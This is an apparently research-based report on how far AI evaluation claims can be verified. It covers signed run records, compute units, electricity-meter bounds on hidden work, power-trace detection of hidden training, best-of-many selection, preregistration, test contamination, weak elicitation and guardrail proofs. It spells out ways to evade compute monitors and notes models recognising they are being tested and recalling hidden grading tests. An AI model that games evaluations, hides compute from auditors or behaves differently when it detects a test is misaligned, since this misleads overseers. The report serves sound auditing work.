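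The policy hash and the word "enforce" show only that somebody configured a control. The evidence that the control held comes from the measured software and its log, so it depends on whether the software captures all of the agent's activity. The project's reference program checks calls when an agent requests a tool. If a permitted tool runs Python code that can reach the internet by itself, the log might show one permitted call and no trace of what the code downloaded. An evaluator would therefore need to block the container's network access separately and keep the gateway's log. TRACE can prove only what the measured software recorded, although OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says it can prove what AI systems "actually did".

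The sample record also lacks separate fields that an evaluation would need for the test set, the model's answers, the score and an auditor's nonce, and it would not show that the developer had run the test twenty times. These gaps are understandable because the format was designed for companies whose agents handle confidential data, and evaluators could add the missing fields. The sample's model field gives a weights hash for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed Anthropic model. A company that uses such a model over the internet never has the weights, so it would have to copy the hash from somewhere else, and the enclave's signature would not prove that the copied hash was correct.

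The TRACE project calls version 0.1 a developer preview and warns that later changes may break compatibility. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the software library in ten weeks, but that figure doesn't show how many organisations produce TRACE records or whether anyone checks them.

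## Measuring the compute an evaluation used

Even a complete log of an agent's tool calls doesn't show how much compute the agent used to produce its answers. Developers report compute in at least five units, and readers usually lack the information to convert between them.

### Five units that do not convert cleanly

| Unit | What it counts | What a reader needs to turn it into FLOP |
|---|---|---|
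| FLOP | Arithmetic operations | Whether the figure includes repeated operations, and the number format |
| Chip-hours | Time for which a job occupied chips | The type of chip, the number format and how busy the chips were |
| Tokens | Text the model read and wrote | The model's active parameters, the length of the texts and whether discarded attempts count |
| Money | A cost or a price | Who paid whom, at what discount and for which chips |
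| Elapsed time | Hours from start to finish | The number of chips, and everything in the chip-hours row |

A forward pass is the calculation by which a language model processes one token. It takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion parameters per token, so a million tokens take about

2 × (17 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

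This estimate leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, which adds more compute as texts get longer. A million tokens is also Epoch AI's limit for one FrontierMath problem. By the same method, Maverick would use at most about 1.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on all 338 problems.

A model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times the compute for the same number of tokens. A reader would therefore have to know how many active parameters OpenAI's model has to convert the 130 billion tokens it reported for its 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents into compute.

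Chip-hours are no easier to convert to operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for NVIDIA's A100 chip that range from 19.5 trillion operations a second for 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion for 8-bit whole numbers. An hour on the same chip can therefore mean 32 times as many operations in one format as in another. Chips also rarely reach their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data.

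Even FLOP has two meanings, because chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and then calculate them again. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Baker and colleagues call the smaller number model FLOP and the larger one hardware FLOP. The two are normally the same when a model is only answering questions.

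### The ceiling for one machine

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second if it does all the arithmetic in full ("dense" arithmetic, in NVIDIA's terms). In an hour, eight of them can do at most

8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Suppose a signed report shows that a server contains eight genuine H100s, and a trustworthy clock shows that a test lasted an hour. The auditor then knows that this server did no more than 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations at 16 bits, or about twice that at 8 bits.

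That limit is very loose, at more than 800 times the compute Maverick needs for a million tokens. A developer that reported one attempt at one FrontierMath problem could therefore have made hundreds. Chips run well below their peak while generating text, so the true number would be lower, but the attestation doesn't show how much lower. It also doesn't cover other machines.

### Counters, bills and inspections

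A more accurate figure requires measuring use as well as capacity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this compute accounting, and distinguishes estimating how much work a customer ran from identifying what kind of work it was.

The most direct method would be a meter inside each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes counting clock cycles or a similar indicator of activity, and giving each chip its own key pair so that an auditor can tell which chip a reading came from. Today's NVIDIA chips already report their power draw, temperature and clock speed, but through software that the operator controls. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent these readings, or replay them from an authorised job while running a hidden one. According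 to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant hardware and attested firmware that would prevent this do not exist yet. Even an accurate cycle count would include cycles the chip spent waiting.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for commercial reasons. An invoice from an independent cloud company is useful evidence because the company wants to charge for every hour. A developer with its own data centre has only the records of its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, and the developer can edit those records. Neither kind of record shows whether a chip-hour went to the reported attempt or to a discarded one.

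Inspectors can make counts of chip-hours more reliable. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the unit that powers each server and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Baker and colleagues expect many methods of counting chip-hours to work, because the measure is coarse and has several physical signs.

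### How much work a power reading can hide

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter ought to limit how much work a machine could have done. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how strong that limit is if the meter is perfect and the operator is trying to cheat. The energy a machine uses over some period is

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀,

where *C*₁ is the number of declared operations, *C*₂ the number of hidden ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂ the energy each kind takes per operation, and *E*₀ the energy the machine uses for everything else. The auditor knows *E* and has checked *C*₁ by other means, but doesn't know the rest. A cheat can make the declared work use as little energy as possible and spend the savings on hidden work.

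The choice of number format and values can save a lot of energy. On an A100, one operation used between 0.79 picojoules (8-bit arithmetic on zeros) and 19.5 picojoules (32-bit arithmetic on numbers that take more energy to process). Even if the auditor knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on which numbers the chip multiplied.

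Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work occupies. Hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, cannot exceed either of two limits. The energy limit is

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26,

where 0.51 picojoules is the lowest cost of a hidden 8-bit operation and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about *E*₀. The time limit is 2 × (1 − *h*), because 8-bit work runs up to twice as fast in whatever time remains. The cheat does best at *h* = 0.42, where both limits come to 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could have done in 16-bit arithmetic.

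That figure assumes that the cheat achieves every saving at once, which may be impossible. In a trial, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy an honest run could have used. The true maximum for this chip therefore lies between 41% and 116%. They also calculated how much the upper figure would fall with further checks and assumptions. Each row below includes the checks and assumptions in the rows above it.

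| What the auditor knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured pieces of a real language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method that is ready for use can measure this from outside. Without it, the limit stays at about 100%. The third row depends on an assumption about the cheat, but the assumption is fairly safe for evaluations because multiplying zeros can't produce answers to the evaluation's questions.

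If the lowest figure, 5.9%, also applied to eight H100s, about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour could still go undetected. In principle, that is enough for nearly 50 million Maverick tokens, or about 50 FrontierMath problems at the full token limit.

### Recognising work from power and traffic

Changes in power use over time provide more information than the total energy used. Training repeats a cycle in which chips calculate, exchange results and update the weights. Four experiments in 2026 used the resulting pattern in power use to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model).

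Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of the chip's own readings, including power and the data moving to and from the chip, on nine types of GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) trained a program only on the declared work and had it flag anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

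| Experiment | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise or attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy across training, inference and other work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Included in the 3% of errors |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.9% detected | 43% detected | 3.06% of other work |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected, but none if the reference recording is faulty | One in 8.8 hours |
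| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute readings, or 87% of runs over a day | 1% of readings, or 0.1% of day-long runs |

In the first two experiments, the hardest disguise to detect mixed occasional small updates to a few parameters with ordinary inference. In the simulation, the hardest to detect was extreme variation in the amount of work per training step. In small trials, an operator using this second disguise needed 93–267% more compute to train equally well.

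A more worrying weakness of Kimpson's method is that the auditor first has to record the declared work on the operator's chips, and the operator may run some training during that recording. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to 340 windows of declared work made the program miss one kind of hidden training entirely. The program raised no alarm on declared work and still recognised ordinary training in tests, so the auditor would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

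A more basic problem for evaluations is that these methods detect training, while a developer that wants a better score can simply run more inference, which is the kind of work it has declared. Twenty attempts at a problem produce the same power pattern as one attempt, only for longer, so the developer has nothing to disguise. Timing can still help if the machine runs only the test, because the developer would then have to explain any activity outside the stated hours.

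Network traffic may also provide evidence of the compute used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. But if the operator runs twenty attempts at a question and sends out only the best answer, the outgoing traffic can be the same as for one attempt. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the seed for each question, so that only one answer is valid.

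### Claims about training compute

Most work on verifying compute concerns training, because several proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

Yonadav Shavit proposed an influential scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) (Chinchilla is a language model):

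1. Each chip occasionally logs a snapshot of the weights it is working on.
2. When an inspector examines the chip, the developer supplies a hashed training transcript, a record of how the run produced those weights.
3. The inspector checks that the transcript is authentic and matches the snapshot, and that the run it describes obeyed the rules.
4. Separate checks on who owns which chips are meant to stop the developer from training on chips nobody knows about.

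Weight snapshots can help verify training compute because training changes the weights. An evaluation leaves the weights unchanged, so a snapshot can identify the model but is the same after one attempt as after a thousand.

Later proposals rely more on evidence from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues propose converting the work a developer declares into chip-hours and comparing the result with meter readings. At half its peak speed, an H100 does about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP should take about 5.6 million chip-hours. If the meters show 7 million, 1.4 million are unexplained. The developer may have hidden some work, or its chips may have run at 40% of their peak instead of 50%. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume an efficiency that developers can achieve in practice, and help honest developers reach it.

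They describe two alternatives. Inspectors could estimate the hardware FLOP from power readings and limit how much of that total the developer may attribute to repeated operations, or match every chip-hour to the power pattern expected from the declared work. Petrie and Aarne also recommend power readings as a cross-check on other data, because the readings are hard to falsify without physically altering the equipment.

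An evaluation would be too small to detect within the margin of error. The 10²⁶ threshold is almost nine million times the compute Maverick would need for all of FrontierMath. An inspector who accounted for 99% of a training run of that size would still miss enough compute for about 87,000 complete runs of the test.

### Certificates for energy and location

Claims about compute at test time need evidence from the test itself, because the answers don't show how much energy they took or where the machine was. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system that records energy use and location in a certificate signed by an enclave, along with hashes of the inputs, program and results. Anyone can check the certificate after the enclave has shut down.

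One example certificate covers a run of SmolLM-135M, a very small open model, on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The run took 1 hour and 5 minutes on a rented machine with an H100 and used about 119 watt-hours, an average of 109 watts. At peak speed, the H100 could have processed more than 10 billion tokens in that time with a model this small, far more than a few hundred questions require. The certificate is therefore useful for reporting energy use but gives little evidence of how many attempts the model made.

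The energy figure is also only an estimate. Programs in a rented virtual machine usually can't directly read power sensors, so the system uses CodeCarbon, a tool that relies on the chip makers' software and published specifications. The signature shows that the approved program recorded 119 watt-hours, but a power meter might have measured a different amount.

The certificate's location measurement combines the cloud company's own information, databases of internet addresses, and the time messages take to reach known servers and return. A dishonest host could route messages through other machines, but this would only add delay. A very short round trip is therefore good evidence that the machine is near the server, while a long one proves little. Akkus and Rimac aim only to identify the country, which wouldn't tell an auditor whether a machine was in the developer's building or a neutral one.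 They present both measurements as proofs of concept and assume that the host and the certificate's owner do not collude.

### How MLPerf and the Green500 check results

Computer engineers have had to compare claims about speed and energy use for years, and their rules for doing so are more detailed than any in AI evaluation. The MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast systems train or run AI models, and the Green500 ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency.

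MLPerf requires entrants to submit their code, scripts, result logs and a description of the system, including its processors, memory and cooling. Competitors then examine each other's entries and have one week to file objections. The second week is for deciding those objections and the third is for corrections, and the results come out in the fourth. Each entrant has one vote on disputes, including those about its own entry, because the rules aim to balance interests rather than exclude them. The committee may overlook faults that change performance by less than 2% and don't affect the ranking.

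Some entries also undergo an audit. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* allows the auditor to examine anything suspicious and requires them to document each step and the entrant's response. For energy measurements, the rules require entrants to leave the system and the power analyser unchanged until publication, and a result that others can't replicate is invalid.

TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology* sets out the method the Green500 uses, which has three quality levels. An entry must meet every requirement of a level to qualify for it.

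| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest meter error | 5% | 2% | 1%, or an approved type of meter |
| Computing nodes measured | About a tenth, or 40 kilowatts' worth | At least an eighth | All |
| Other equipment in use | Network measured or estimated | All measured or estimated | All measured |
| Reading | Average power in the main phase | The same, plus the whole run and a series of readings | Total energy in the main phase, plus average power for the whole run |
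| Power when idle | Optional | Required | Required |

Approved meters include those on a list kept by SPEC, an organisation that sets computer benchmarks. SPEC's *PTDaemon® Interface* also restricts their use, for example by banning external current sensors and automatic changes to the measuring range.

Scogland, Azose and colleagues studied eight supercomputer centres and found that, under the earlier rules, results could vary by up to 20% depending on the timing of the measurement, and by a further 10–15% because the samples were too small. The Green500 and TOP500 adopted some of the stricter rules the researchers proposed.

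Strict rules may also discourage entrants. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes a standard that 20 organisations helped to develop for measuring the energy use of devices that draw from microwatts to megawatts. But measuring energy is optional, and only two entries in the September 2025 round of MLPerf's inference benchmark included power results, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

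AI evaluators could adopt the quality levels fairly easily. A compute figure might get one grade if the developer estimated it from tokens, a higher one if an outsider metered some of the machines, and the highest if an outsider metered them all. Keeping the system unchanged until publication would also let an auditor repeat the test. Review by competitors would be harder to copy, because AI companies won't show each other their code. Both sets of rules also cover only the system that the entrant declares, so they wouldn't catch a developer that understates its compute by using an undeclared machine.

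### Extra attempts, prepared answers and selection

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of attempts. If the developer secretly makes 20 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The developer still has to recognise the right answer, and might use a larger model to choose it. If each attempt takes Maverick 100,000 tokens, the compute required is roughly as follows.

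| Work | Compute |
|---|---|
| The one attempt the developer reports | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| All 20 attempts | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| A judge with 200 billion active parameters reading them all | 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The answer took about 255 times the reported compute, most of it used to choose the answer. The total is still only 3% of what eight H100s could theoretically do in an hour, so the developer could hide the work on one ordinary server.

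Meters on the official test machine would miss the extra attempts and the judge if those ran elsewhere. They would also miss answers that the developer prepared the day before. A model that only has to copy out a stored answer uses very little energy, so cheating would make it look unusually efficient. The transcript of the winning attempt may be genuine and still contain no sign of the other 19 or of the judge.

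An auditor is unlikely to find the other server, so it is more practical to keep that server's results from reaching the test. The auditor hashes everything on the test machine, disconnects the machine from outside networks and only then loads the questions and seeds. The machine answers each question once and sends the answers straight to the auditor. The other server could still run at full speed, but it would have neither the questions nor a way to pass on its answers. This method doesn't help if the questions leaked beforehand.

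### Proving "at least X" and "no more than X"

A developer can prove that it used at least a certain amount of compute by presenting the work. If an auditor reruns a random sample of 10,000 committed transcripts and finds them genuine, the developer almost certainly did most of that work, whatever else it did on other machines. To prove that it used no more than a certain amount, the developer must show that no other work took place anywhere.

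The purpose of a test determines whether "at least X" or "no more than X" is the more useful claim about its compute. When a company tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon, outsiders worry that it didn't try hard enough to find out, so they need "at least X". X should be measured in attempts or tokens rather than FLOP or energy, because a chip can run up both of the latter by multiplying zeros. When a company advertises a high score achieved with little compute, readers need "no more than X".

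The standard way to establish an upper limit is subtraction:

hidden work ≤ total capacity − verified work.

Scher and Thiergart explain that a data centre's operator can show it had no room for a forbidden training run by proving that its chips were busy with other work. An inspector can then check many claims that the other work used at least a certain amount of compute, instead of a single claim that hidden work used no more than a certain amount. This method works best when the chips are fully occupied. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the limit on hidden work falls to zero if the declared work uses the machine's whole capacity.

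Subtraction requires a complete list of the developer's chips, including any it rents or has hidden, and very accurate accounting. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a day. If inspectors verified 99% of that compute, the remaining 1% would be enough to run Maverick on the whole FrontierMath benchmark about 740 times. The method can therefore rule out a large secret training run but not a few extra attempts at a benchmark.

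With a sealed machine, an auditor can support a narrower claim. If eight H100s worked for an hour on questions that nobody outside had seen, and nothing else entered the machine, at most 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP went into the answers after the questions arrived, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The limit excludes training and is probably far above what the model used, but the auditor can establish it without finding the developer's other computers. An auditor who wants a lower limit can allow fewer chips or less time.

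## What a valid record leaves unproved

If every signature on an evaluation record is genuine, every control held and the metered compute matches the stated compute, readers know what happened in one run. They still don't know how many other runs the developer could have reported instead, whether the test questions were in the model's training data, whether a better set-up would have raised the score, or whether the test measures the ability named in the headline.

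### The best of 27 variants

Meta's experimental chat model was one of many the company tested on LMArena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled contests on the site and identified 27 unnamed models that Meta was testing in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. It also counted ten from Google between January and March. A company could see the results of its private tests and publish only the model it preferred.

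This kind of selection inflates a score even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose that *n* variants have the same true score *μ* and that each measured score has a standard error of *σ*. The highest measured score is then, on average,

*μ* + *e*ₙ*σ*,

where *e*ₙ is the expected largest value among *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
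|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*ₙ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

If 27 equally good variants are each scored with a standard error of one point, the highest score will overstate that variant's performance by about two points. A signed record of that run would still be accurate in every detail.

Estimates differ on how much testing several variants raises an LMArena score. Singh and colleagues' simulations are reported inconsistently, with the body of the paper giving a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants and a summary giving about 100 from testing ten. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about five points, close to what 3,000 votes should give.

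Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary chance. That is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of ordinary chance. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.)

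LMArena's better argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the effect of early luck shrinks. The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. However, it marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the release.

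Scoring the chosen variant on new votes removes the luck from its score, but it is still the variant chosen for pleasing voters most. Suppose the variants' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 27 would then appear about 2.8 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would be real. That half would reflect skill at pleasing Arena's voters, which Meta's entry seems to have done partly through long answers and emoticons.

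### Registering and logging runs

Drug companies used to hide unfavourable trial results, and most countries now require them to register a clinical trial's methods in advance. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a similar protocol for AI evaluations. They point out that developers' reports on new models reveal very little about whether the company ran other benchmarks and left them out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, developers must also say whether they registered this publicly or with a credible third party.

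A useful registration would include the hashes of the model, test and harness, the settings, the number of attempts, the pass mark and a promise to publish the result whatever it is. PRML, a small open-source tool, does part of this by hashing a file of nine fields and getting a timestamp from an independent authority. Its developer writes in Manifund's *PRML* that this proves only that somebody set the criteria first, and that PRML can't yet link the criteria to evidence from the run. An enclave could link them by including the registration's hash in the signed record.

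Hardly anyone registers evaluations. According to the same page, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting format, found no registration on record for any of 635 benchmarks. PRML's developer read 29 published case studies from a testing programme in Singapore and could work out the rule for passing in only three.

Registration doesn't prevent a developer from testing 27 variants privately, registering the best one and running it again under full attestation. The second run would expose a high score that came from lucky random choices of tokens. But if the variant had won because it happened to suit those particular questions, its registered score would be inflated too.

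A log of every run would reveal the practice runs, but only if nobody can run the test outside the log or outsiders can detect such runs. A developer can run a public benchmark on any computer it owns, so it can leave runs out of its log. Arena is in a better position because only it can collect its visitors' votes. Singh and colleagues want it to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Arena does this only for public models, and it will not stop a public model's test once it has begun.

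An evaluator with a secret test set can also count every submission. The developer can still practice on similar questions, but it has never seen the secret ones, so it can't pick the variant that happened to score well on them.

An accurate log can still be incomplete. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for keeping tamper-evident records of AI agents' runs. All the stored records passed verification, but three entire streams of evidence were missing. The developers noticed only when they compared the records with a list of what the system should have captured. An auditor needs a similar list of expected runs from a source other than the log.

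Outside evaluators can also register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its protocol on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would qualify, and then applied it to six models released later. Its settings therefore could not have been chosen to suit those models. However, an evaluator who registers early should publish only a commitment to the questions, because the next model may be trained on any questions that are public.

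### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. An enclave can keep questions secret during a run and afterwards, but it can't undo earlier exposure. A hash of the weights doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how contamination affects scores by training small models on ordinary text plus up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million parameters,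 and much larger models may need fewer copies because they memorise more easily.

Contamination also affects current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in one of them. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

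When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. This drop probably overstates the effect of contamination, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its published scores imply that it correctly answered about 92% of the questions it had reproduced and 86% of the others. Contamination might therefore have added only a few points, or far more if the model had also seen the other questions without reproducing them, and only a test on new questions could show which.

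Agents can also recall the hidden tests used to grade their work. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but the task doesn't include. While solving tasks normally, it stated such rules in 9 of 63 cases, compared with one for its predecessor. These counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them.

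Developers can search their training data for test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its developers searched all their data for runs of eight tokens that matched any of 208 benchmarks. They removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks they report, and even the worst-affected data source had matches in only 0.026% of documents. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies leaves paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data based on the questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that restricting access to a test may not stop its questions from reaching a model indirectly, for example when one model trains on another's answers.

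Outsiders can't reliably detect the contamination that remains. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination and levels of access. Writing the test questions only after the developer has committed to the weights is safer, although the model may still have trained on very similar questions.

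### Weak set-ups and recognised tests

A signed record shows which prompt, tools and token budget were used, but not whether the developer brought out the model's full ability, a task evaluators call elicitation. Benchmarking software can also understate that ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one widely used program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. An enclave would have signed that program's hash and the wrong scores it produced. Ordinary settings such as temperature also affect scores. In the same experiments, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little or no contamination.

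Developers normally want high scores, so they have a reason to elicit well. In a test for dangerous abilities the incentive is reversed, because a low score makes it easier to release the model. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. In a test with ten attempts, it would fail every time with probability

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

while a user who tried 200 times would have a 98% chance of at least one success. The record of ten failures would be genuine, but it would be poor evidence that the model can't do the task.

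An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the set-up, checking that the harness accepts known solutions, and trying more than one configuration. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model with reasoning and its provider's filter both on, and with both off. These steps still don't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, because somebody may later find a better prompt.

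A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Models' reasoning sometimes includes remarks that they are probably being tested. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes a remark by GPT-5.2, during a programming task, that hidden tests would check its work. This is harmless in programming, where programmers expect tests. It matters more when evaluators want to know how a model tends to behave, because good behaviour during a detected test may not carry over to ordinary use.

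The transcript only partly shows whether a model recognised a test, because the model can do so without mentioning it. Attestation wouldn't help, since the weights are the same whether or not the model recognises the test. It might even make the test easier to recognise, because a machine with no network, a fresh set of files and a strict timer doesn't look much like an ordinary office computer. Evaluators can make their tasks more realistic and compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use, but neither step shows that the model was unaware of the test.

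### Whether the test measures what the headline claims

A test is valid if its scores measure what people take them to measure. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs, and developers used it for more than a year to measure programming ability. Epoch AI once described its error rate as relatively low. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that were not in the instructions, such as a particular function name.

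Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could fairly solve them, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one of them, the model remembered the project's later release notes. OpenAI examined three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions.

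OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best models were passing 80.3% of all the tasks, so by that estimate they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They could do this partly because some tests accept incomplete solutions.

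SWE-bench Verified has lax tests as well as overly strict ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for half of the benchmark's tasks, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submitted solutions. The five leading agents' scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average, and all of the top 30 agents changed rank. Neither perfect attestation of the original runs nor registration would have revealed that the tests were lax. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* states that registration offers "no guarantees of greater construct validity".

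*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about this limit in its own system. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's inputs and answers for harmful content or errors. The system runs a public guardrail and a company's private agent together in an enclave, and the hardware signs a statement that the guardrail checked a particular answer. The enclave made most steps 25–38% slower. In trials, users could detect every attempt to alter the guardrail, the signed statement or the answer.

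The guardrails were much less reliable than the signatures. One, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe items, and 13% of the items it labelled safe were unsafe. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest company can also study it to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore say nobody should interpret or advertise their proof as a proof of safety. They recommend that users ask for guardrails that researchers have tested and generally regard as good.

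### The value and danger of a narrow proof

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes signed records for AI systems that help funding agencies score applications. The records would show that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the original application, but not that the model was unbiased or the rules sensible. Bicakci argues that this "narrower claim is still valuable" because it allows part of a hidden process to be checked.

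If a signed record settled how a run took place, critics could examine the test instead of guessing at the compute. This is a good argument when the test is public. Only OpenAI knows how it ran o3 in December 2024, but anyone with enough skill can look for faults in SWE-bench Verified. The argument is weaker for secret tests. Keeping the questions secret protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them, and FrontierMath turned out to contain many.

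Critics worry that cryptographic attestation will make a weak test look more trustworthy than it is. Carro and colleagues report a similar concern about evaluation factsheets, which can make questionable practices look respectable afterwards and create "a false sense of quality". Jin and colleagues call the danger a "misalignment of trust". Even the browser lock icon, which Trask and colleagues hope to imitate, shows only that the connection is secure, so a fraudulent shop can have one too.

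The checks behind a seal may also be ineffective. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) finds that nine of 13 automatic checks in regular use had no detectable power to separate good work from bad. The system's records did not reveal this, because a "pass" looked the same whether a check had worked, had not run or could not fail. Signing those records would have made them harder to forge, but would not have shown which checks worked.

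Critics worry that readers will mistake proof that a test ran for proof that the agent is safe. This is a reasonable prediction, but there is little direct evidence yet on how readers respond to attested scores. Evaluators can guard against the mistake by running each test on examples with known answers and publishing its error rates beside the signed score. A customer who reads that a guardrail misses 46% of unsafe items is unlikely to take proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety.

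## Lessons from exams and vehicle emissions tests

Exam boards and car regulators also certify tests whose takers have a reason to cheat. Researchers have looked for failures in both fields by paying students to cheat on supervised exams and by driving certified cars on public roads with instruments on board. Their results give a rough idea of what to expect when someone certifies the conditions of an AI evaluation.

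### Supervising a candidate at home

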